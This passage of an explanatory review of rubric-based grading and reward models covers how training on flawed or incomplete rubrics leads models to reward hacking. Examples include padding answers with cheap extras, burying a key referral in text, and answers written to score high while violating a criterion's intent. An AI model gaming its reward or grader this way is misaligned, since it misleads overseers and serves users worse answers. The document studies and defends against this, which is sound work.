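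Fan and Yoon emphasize MetaRubric's lead of 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO, but changing the training algorithm also produced most of that gain. MetaRubric's lead over the best alternative is nine, one and six questions. One alternative did slightly better than MetaRubric on HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B. The method looks promising, but its advantage is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run.

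Letting the rubric's wording and weights change mattered more than checking for missing content. Keeping the wording and weights fixed lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. Training with a flawed grader can still improve a model, and in the PubMedQA table, ordinary GRPO improved all three models.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

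Even an accurate grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To separate this problem from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the original model. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

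Without the rubric, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. This was to be expected from the rubrics. A model classified 90.2% of their weight as rewarding an answer for including something, and only 8.6% as checking that content was true or that the answer avoided something undesirable. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

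*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the aggregation rule instead. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missing decision with easy extras. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on this reward answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

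The model's score on criteria of this kind, which training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A version with answers 42% shorter scored 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer earned points only by meeting a whole group raised the score to 34.9, and using one overall rating based on the full list raised it to 36.7. For the shop, a group might contain the return limit and the next step, so that a reply would have to get the limit right to earn the 3 points for the next step. But both scores are still far below the untrained model's, so the aggregation rule can explain only part of the drop. The same kind of training improved creative and other writing by 16 points on the paper's measure of appropriateness, so it doesn't always lower scores.

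An incomplete rubric may also mislead human raters. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators choose between answers using either human-written or model-generated rubrics, and reports that they struggled when the generated rubrics were poor. Gemini's accuracy on the same kind of task fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, close to guessing.

### Checking a rubric before training

Ideally, a team would find such gaps before spending money on training. Roy and colleagues' PReMISE offers four ways to examine a rubric together with the model that will apply it.

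- **Structure.** Three models check whether each criterion measures one thing, is free of contradictions, can be judged from the material supplied, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** The method measures alpha between three graders, how often one grader changes its verdict between runs, and how far scores survive a rewording of the criterion.
- **Preference fit.** A grader with the rubric should pick the answer that people preferred. The criteria should also apply to the prompts in question and measure more than one underlying quality.
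- **Adversarial robustness.** One model writes answers that aim for a high score on a criterion while violating its intent. The grader scores them, and another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether the high-scoring ones are real violations.

Roy and colleagues applied these checks to rubrics from PReMISE and five earlier methods. PReMISE, Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from people's choices between answers, while AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The last column shows the share of adversarial attempts that got a high score and that the checking model confirmed as violations.

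| Source of rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Alpha | Matches human preference | Successful violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

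No source is best on every measure. Graders agreed well on Inverse CAI's criteria, but those criteria were the easiest to exploit, so agreement evidently doesn't guarantee robustness, just as it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Auto-Rubric looks strong in the last two columns, but criteria that rarely apply are hard to exploit and not very useful. Its average criterion applied to only 3% of prompts in the one collection where Roy and colleagues measured this.

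One of PReMISE's two repairs keeps only the criteria on which the answer people preferred usually scores higher. It would drop a criterion about length, for instance, if that criterion separated many pairs of answers but favoured the preferred one only half the time. This selection raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Part of that gain may only undo harm from bad criteria. In one test, the grader Kimi K2.5 scored 70.5% both with the repaired rubric and with no rubric.

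The other repair rewrites criteria using examples of answers that the grader wrongly accepted or rejected. A rewrite might specify when the criterion applies or what not to reward, or cap the score if something essential is missing. Each rewrite had to reduce successful violations without lowering reliability on a development set. The violation rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while reliability (alpha) fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Allowing a larger loss of reliability reduced the violation rate to 29.9%, with an alpha of 0.488. Both versions made the criteria harder to cheat, but neither improved the match with human preferences.

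The violation rates are approximate. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers and identified 19 violations. The checking model flagged 22, including 16 of those 19. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these rubrics, so it is unclear whether a lower violation rate in this test leads to less reward hacking.

### Does detail close gaps or open new ones?

Roy and colleagues argue that concrete criteria are easier to exploit because they provide a precise target. For example, an answer can make its claims look well supported when they aren't. PReMISE's criteria were easier to exploit than AgentEval's four general ones. But Inverse CAI, which averaged fewer than three criteria per rubric, was the easiest to exploit, so a short rubric doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. And the rewrites that made PReMISE's criteria harder to exploit did so largely by adding conditions and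 exclusions.

The content of a rubric's detail therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Adding a fact that responses should mention gives the policy model another way to earn points, while adding a sentence about what doesn't count can remove one. This is an inference from several studies, none of which trained models on rubrics that differed only in this respect.

Clearer wording may also not be enough. Fan and Yoon's method lengthened the average HealthBench criterion from 40.8 to 46.3 words during training. They then trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on the finished rubric from the start, and it scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard. The model scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary GRPO with the original rubric, and 13.02 with the full method. The revised rubric apparently did worse than the one it replaced, perhaps because its weights and wording suited the errors of a model late in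 training.

Yang and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all found reward hacking, but they took most of their training rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of model-generated rubrics, so their results aren't fully independent evidence about rubrics in general. Fan and Yoon also saw training reward rise while a stricter panel's scores fell, using HealthBench's physician-written criteria, so having experts write the criteria doesn't prevent the problem.

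Some results are less discouraging. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rubric's score as uninformative once a model has trained on it, and instead uses separate measures that the model hadn't trained on. On those measures, adding an expert-based rubric to a reward for finding relevant documents raised answer quality slightly, from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another.

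### What people think of the trained models

Most of the evidence for reward hacking is disagreement between one set of models and another. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on single criteria and got a macro F1 of about 0.80, but their finding that the original model gave better answers overall relies only on the panel. Models can be unreliable at such overall judgements. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers without a rubric, and one chose the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs while the other chose it in 90.3%.

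Researchers can rely less on such verdicts if they already know the grader's flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test setup in which researchers plant known biases in a grader to study how these trigger reward hacking during training. Knowing the biases makes it easier to tell which one a policy model is exploiting, but it doesn't show whether people would find the model's answers worse.

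Goel and colleagues asked human experts, who preferred the trained model's research plans overall. But the plans became less feasible as they covered more, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers became more complete but worse in other ways. The overall verdicts may differ because a researcher can use a long, thorough plan, while a parent with a feverish baby needs to know quickly whether to call a doctor.

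## How can one rubric be written and tested for both kinds of grader?

Many of the failures described so far began with a gap in the rubric, which people filled from experience and models filled in some other way. Several research groups have published procedures for finding and closing such gaps before the real grading starts. The procedures differ mainly in which results people check, and each leaves some unchecked.

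### Writing the text

Halterman and Keith divide every category of a codebook into the same labelled parts, so that people can read it easily and a program can remove or reorder the parts. The table paraphrases their entry for riots, from the codebook on violence in Pakistan.

| Part | Purpose | Entry for a riot |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The exact word to return | RIOT |
| Definition | The core meaning, usually in one sentence | A violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent |
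| Clarification | Further conditions for including a case | Neither group can be a state force, except in some events with several clashes |
| Negative clarification | Similar cases that belong elsewhere | Students fighting the police are a violent political demonstration |
| Positive example | A text that fits | Members of two rival student groups clash, and five are shot |
| Negative example | A text that doesn't fit, with the reason | A mob beats police officers who raided a gambling den |

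A general instruction comes before the entries, and a reminder about the form of the answer follows the text to be labelled.

Halterman and Keith compared this format with the original codebooks on three collections of political texts. The scores are F1, averaged over categories and weighted by category size.

| Texts | Llama-8B, original | Llama-8B, new format | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, new format |
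|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| US protests | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Party manifestos | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The format helped a great deal with US protests, even though that codebook has no examples. It made no real difference with the manifestos, which have 142 categories. Halterman and Keith restructured the codebooks by hand, so some of the gain may come from their editing rather than the layout. They tested the format only on models, and the human labels came from people who had used the original codebooks, so it is unknown whether people grade better with the new format.

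Separate parts do make contradictions easier to spot. One negative example for "violent political demonstration" is an attack on two brothers by rivals in a land dispute, which the codebook calls a riot because the motive isn't political. But an attack on two people hardly fits the definition of a riot as a clash between sizeable groups, so a model that learns from the example would learn to contradict that definition.

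Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025), in *Introducing HALC*, start from a codebook that already works for people and give six rules for turning it into a prompt:

- **Completeness.** Include the definition, instructions, examples and permitted answers, and add anything else the model needs.
- **Clarity.** Give examples or visible signs of abstract ideas.
- **Structure.** Put the parts in an order in which each builds on the last.
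- **Conciseness.** Cut filler and needless repetition.
- **Comprehensibility.** Write simple sentences, keep to one term for each idea and avoid negations.
- **Explicitness.** Remove phrases with more than one possible meaning.

A translation can follow these rules and still change which texts count. In one human codebook, a text doesn't count as discussing climate change if it merely mentions "climate change" or "climate protection". The prompt version lists action to prevent climate change as one of four signs that a reader's comment is about the topic, and gives "climate protection" as an example. A comment that contains only that phrase could fail under the codebook and pass under the prompt. The human coders were told to apply the codebook more liberally to short comments, so the prompt may match what they did in practice. Even so, someone should check a translation for such changes.

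In the full HALC procedure, people first write a codebook, label a sample with it and check that they agree. The researchers then translate the codebook, run the model five times on each text, take the majority answer and compare it with the human labels. If agreement is too low, they revise the prompt or change the model, and record the reason for each change. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for three tasks. The human figures for the manifesto tasks are ranges across five countries.

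| Task | Human coders | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a manifesto sentence about migration? | 0.86–1.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Is it about immigration or integration? | 0.68–0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| What is the tone of a paragraph in an annual report? | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Only the second task comes close to human agreement. The figures for tone are also a little high, because Reich and colleagues revised the tone prompt on the same paragraphs they used to test it. They didn't run the untranslated codebooks for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the six rules contributed.

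An earlier part of the study suggests that the choice of human labels to compare the model with matters as much as the prompt. Alpha rose by 0.10 on average when Reich and colleagues used labels they had agreed on among themselves instead of labels from trained coders. Taking the majority of five runs added only 0.01. But the three researchers also wrote the prompts, so their labels and prompts probably reflect the same understanding of the categories.

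### Finding unclear wording without human labels

Chakrabarti and colleagues look for unclear wording by giving a model two versions of one policy. They call the method *binocular labeling*, and it works as follows:

1. People write a content policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it, changing as much of the language as possible while keeping the meaning, and people lightly correct the result.
3. A labelling tool powered by GPT-4 applies both versions to the same posts.
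4. People review only the posts on which the labels differ, and choose the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
5. They revise the policy to fix the wording behind the mismatches, then repeat the process until the F1 between the two versions is above 0.9.

The method saves a lot of work. Suppose each version flags 220 of 1,000 posts, 200 of them flagged by both. F1 is then 200/220, or 0.91, which is high enough to stop. People review only the 40 mismatches and skip the other 960 posts.

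If both versions lead the tool to the same wrong label, nobody will notice the error. Shared errors are quite likely, because one tool applies both versions and may bring the same biases to each. An error rate of 3% among the 960 matching posts would leave about 29 wrong labels. Checking a random sample of the matches would take little work and help guard against this. If people checked 100 of them and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%.

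Chakrabarti and colleagues say a clear policy should produce agreement of 0.9 among people, but the procedure measures agreement between two sets of machine labels. A policy could pass this test even if human reviewers disagree about how to apply it.

They used the resulting labels to train CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model. For each subject, they wrote policies that ranged from permissive to strict, so the same post often had opposite labels under different ones. A model can't learn these labels by relying on a general idea of hate speech, so it has to use the policy's text. This may avoid the attachment to old labels that Mishra and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

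On policies and posts kept out of training, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. But the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so any errors from that procedure would appear in both. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, the two models tied at 0.84.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) keeps the wording of the rules fixed and varies how the grader interprets them. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. It judged each conversation 12 times, each time with instructions to follow a different principle of legal interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them broadly in line with the rule's purpose.

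The measure of disagreement is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of readings that reach each verdict. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 if all 12 readings agree, 1 if they split evenly and about 0.41 if one dissents.

A second model then sees three conversations on which readings of a rule differed, and proposes ten rewordings of the rule. The method keeps the rewording with the lowest average entropy and repeats until the improvement is less than 0.01 or ten rounds have passed. In another version, He, Nadeem and colleagues train the rewriting model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for departing from the original wording. The table shows the best revisions of five disputed rules, tested on 5,000 new conversations.

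| Original: the response must... | Entropy | Revised: the response must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and related rights | 0.345 | Not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
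| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change in meaning in these five. But the first revision changes some verdicts. A neutral account of how medieval courts used torture neither opposes nor promotes it, so it would fail the original rule and pass the new one. People can easily miss such a change when they only compare the two sentences, but they would probably notice it if they graded a few borderline replies with each version.

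The entropy may also have fallen because nearly all replies would pass the new prohibitions, since few everyday chatbot replies promote slavery or violate anyone's freedom of religion. A rule that every reply passes has an entropy of zero but can't separate good replies from bad ones, so anyone who uses this method should check the pass rate as well as the agreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent, and Han and Kim's experiment with edited rubrics suggests the same.

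These results make HALC's advice to avoid negations look doubtful. Three of the five revisions turned a positive duty into a prohibition, and agreement rose. Halterman and Keith have a separate part for exclusions. Reich and colleagues' final prompts also list exclusions, such as policies for the whole population that don't concern migrants. It is hard to define the limits of a category without stating what it excludes.

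### Setting the right level of strictness

A clear rubric can still be too strict or too lenient. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three drafts of a rubric for legal arguments based on real Chinese court judgments. GPT-5.5 scored each argument from 0 to 4 on whether it cited relevant law, whether it kept to the assigned side and the given facts, and whether its conclusion followed. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last two columns compare GPT-5.5 with a practising lawyer on the same 200 answers.

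| Draft | Average, all answers | Scores of 3 or 4 | GPT-5.5 | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 77.3 | 79.8% | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict | 58.0 | 40.0% | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Calibrated | 73.0 | 70.2% | 71.3 | 75.5 |

With the checklist, fluent answers got high marks even if they missed important constraints, and the best models came so close to full marks that they were hard to tell apart. The strict draft treated ordinary omissions almost like a failure to answer. The calibrated draft gives partial credit for omissions and reserves severe penalties for serious faults. For example, an answer that cites no law gets 0 for citation but can still earn some credit for its reasoning. An answer that argues for the wrong side gets 0 for following the task and at most 2 for its argument.

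The checklist draft's average score was the closest to the lawyer's, at 1.3 points away, compared with 4.2 for the calibrated draft. But averages can be close even when the scores for individual answers differ. With the calibrated rubric, GPT-5.5's scores correlated at only 0.312 with the average of two lawyers' scores across 280 answers. On exam questions with a reference answer, the correlation with human reviewers was 0.910. Han and colleagues compare the three drafts only by their averages and the spread of scores, so it is unclear whether calibration brought the scores for individual answers closer to the lawyers'.

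The lawyers agreed with each other moderately well, with a weighted kappa of between 0.56 and 0.68 on the three criteria, so their disagreement probably doesn't explain all of the gap. Part of it may come from a late change to the rubric, after which GPT-5.5 rescored one criterion but the lawyers didn't. There are also signs that GPT-5.5 favours its own family's style. Its average score for GPT-5.4 Mini was 91.7, compared with the lawyers' 76.7, but its average for Gemini 3 Flash was 70.8, compared with their 82.5. The grader didn't see the models' names, and two models are too few to settle the question.

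### Deciding whether a model may replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a team can stop paying people to grade. Even a good correlation isn't enough to decide this. The test requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 examples.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and a model each grade the same 100 of the shop's replies as pass or fail. The test first compares Ana with the model by checking, for each reply, whose verdict matches more of Ben's and Carla's. If Ana passes a reply that the model, Ben and Carla all fail, the model is closer. If Ana and the model give the same verdict, they tie.

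Say the model is closer on 8 replies, Ana is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. A tie counts in favour of both, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 88% of the replies, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 92%. Calderon and colleagues call these figures *advantage probabilities*.

Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be slightly worse. The test subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ana's figure and checks whether the model's figure is reliably higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. With an ε of 0.1, the model needs to beat 82%. Its figure is 88%, but with only 100 replies, a six-point lead could easily be chance, so the model doesn't win against Ana. With an ε of 0.2, it needs to beat 72% and wins comfortably.

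The test repeats this with Ben set aside, then with Carla, and corrects for making three comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, in this case two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting on ten sets of human-labelled data. On nine of the ten, at least one of the 24 combinations of model and prompt passed the test. With that many combinations, this doesn't mean that a typical model would pass. A team should choose its model and prompt first, then run the test on new examples.

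The allowance can also let a useless grader pass the test. If all three people agree on every reply, passing 90 and failing 10, a model that passes everything ties with each person on 90 replies and loses on 10. With an ε of 0.2, that model passes the test even though it caught none of the bad replies. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for lopsided labels, and a team could also include plenty of failures in its sample.

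A pass shows only that the model's labels are in line with those of these raters, who may all misread the rubric in the same way. For that reason, Calderon and colleagues seem to claim too much when they write that researchers who have applied the procedure can rely on the model's labels with confidence.

### One criterion, revised

This invented example combines these checks. The electronics shop's rubric has a single pass-or-fail criterion, "The reply is helpful and factual." The case is again the headphones bought 40 days ago, with a 30-day limit.

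In the first trial, three employees and a model independently grade 60 replies and give a reason for each verdict. All three employees fail "You have 60 days to return them", but the model passes it because nobody told it the return limit. The employees split on "Sorry, it's too late to return these" because one of them thinks a factual reply must give the number of days. They also split on a reply that explains the limit but offers no further help.

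These disagreements have three different causes: the model lacks a fact, the boundary of "factual" is unclear, and the criterion combines two qualities that don't always occur together. Averaging the scores or adding more graders would hide all three.

In the rewrite, the author makes two criteria, one for the return limit and one for the next step. The shop's manager decides that a refusal must state the limit, because customers may want to check it. The employees' and model's votes couldn't have settled this, because it depends on what the shop wants. The author then writes the first criterion in Halterman and Keith's format.

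| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | LIMIT_STATED |
| Definition | The reply tells the customer that the 30-day return limit has passed. |
| Clarification | The wording doesn't matter if the number of days is clear. |
| Negative clarification | A refusal without the number of days fails. Tone and advice belong to other criteria. |
| Positive example | "Sorry, returns close after 30 days, so it's too late." |
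| Negative example | "Sorry, it's too late to return these." The number of days is missing. |

The two examples are nearly the same, so a grader can see exactly what makes the difference.

Another model rephrases the criterion, and the model grader applies both versions to 200 new replies. The verdicts differ on six, most of which give the limit as "a month". The manager decides that replies saying "a month" fail, because a customer who came back on day 31 of a 31-day month would be too late.

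The employees also check 50 replies on which the verdicts matched. One of these gives the limit as 30 days "from delivery", and both versions passed it. The shop counts from the date of purchase, which every employee knows but nobody had written down. Binocular labeling alone would have missed this error. The author adds both points to the clarifications.

To test whether the model grader follows the rubric's text, the author changes the return limit from 30 days to 45 in a copy of the rubric and updates the examples to match. The customer's return is now within the limit, so a reply that refuses it because of a 30-day limit should fail. If the model grader still passes that reply, the problem is the grader, and more rewording may not help.

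In the final test, the model and three employees who had no part in the revision grade 100 new replies with the finished rubric. About half of the replies contain a mistake, so a grader that passes everything can't do well. If the employees disagree with one another, the rubric needs more work. If they agree but the model doesn't, the author checks whether the model errs by being too strict or too lenient, and tries adding an instruction for it or using a different model. The author then uses the alternative annotator test to decide whether the model can grade on its own.

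The manager also reads a few replies on which everyone agreed, in case the rubric is clear but wrong. Finally, the author dates the new version and has people regrade any older replies that the changes affect, such as those that say "a month". Otherwise the model would follow the new rule while the human scores still reflected the old one, as happened in Huynh and colleagues' experiment and in Han and Kim's.

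### One text or a shared core with notes

A team could give people and models the same document. The main argument for this is that the scores then mean the same thing. If a person and a model disagree, the team can rule out a difference in instructions, and a correction to the text reaches everyone at once. Improvements can also help both kinds of grader, as Nakamura and colleagues' clarified codebook did.

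Reich and colleagues discuss proposals by Chew and colleagues and by Törnberg to involve the model in writing the codebook for people. They accept that this would keep the human and model versions consistent, but worry that authors would drop ideas that are hard to code in favour of ones that a model can apply easily. A rubric is meant to measure something people care about, so there seems to be good reason for people to decide the criteria before a model sees them.

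The alternative is a shared core with separate notes for each kind of grader. The core contains the definitions, boundaries, examples, weights and aggregation rule. The notes for people might cover training sessions, breaks and whom to ask about a hard case. The notes for a model might cover the answer format, whether to score one criterion per call and how many times to run the model.

The argument for separate notes is that graders need different help. Calderon and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step brought no general benefit, while 34 of the 41 best prompts in Reich and colleagues' first study listed the steps to follow. Such instructions may suit one model and not another, and a human rater has no use for them. Models may also need notes that correct their habits. He, Nadeem and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to read rules broadly. Similarly,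 in US party manifestos, Reich and colleagues' models often labelled general statements about diversity or national values as about migration, and only about half of their "migration" labels matched the human ones. A note telling the model to count only explicit references might help.

Notes written only for the model can turn into a different rubric. If people count an implied reference to migrants but the model's note excludes it, people and the model are no longer measuring the same thing. Any note that would change the correct score of an answer, such as a rule that "a month" doesn't count as 30 days, belongs in the core rubric, where people can see and follow it too. An instruction to return a single word can stay in the model's notes.

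None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly. The shared core seems the better choice because it keeps one standard while letting a team adapt the procedure to each grader. Notes written for one model may need changing when a team switches to another. Tai and Li's revision based on Gemma's errors, for example, would have harmed Llama's accuracy less if they had put it in a note for Gemma alone and left the standard unchanged.
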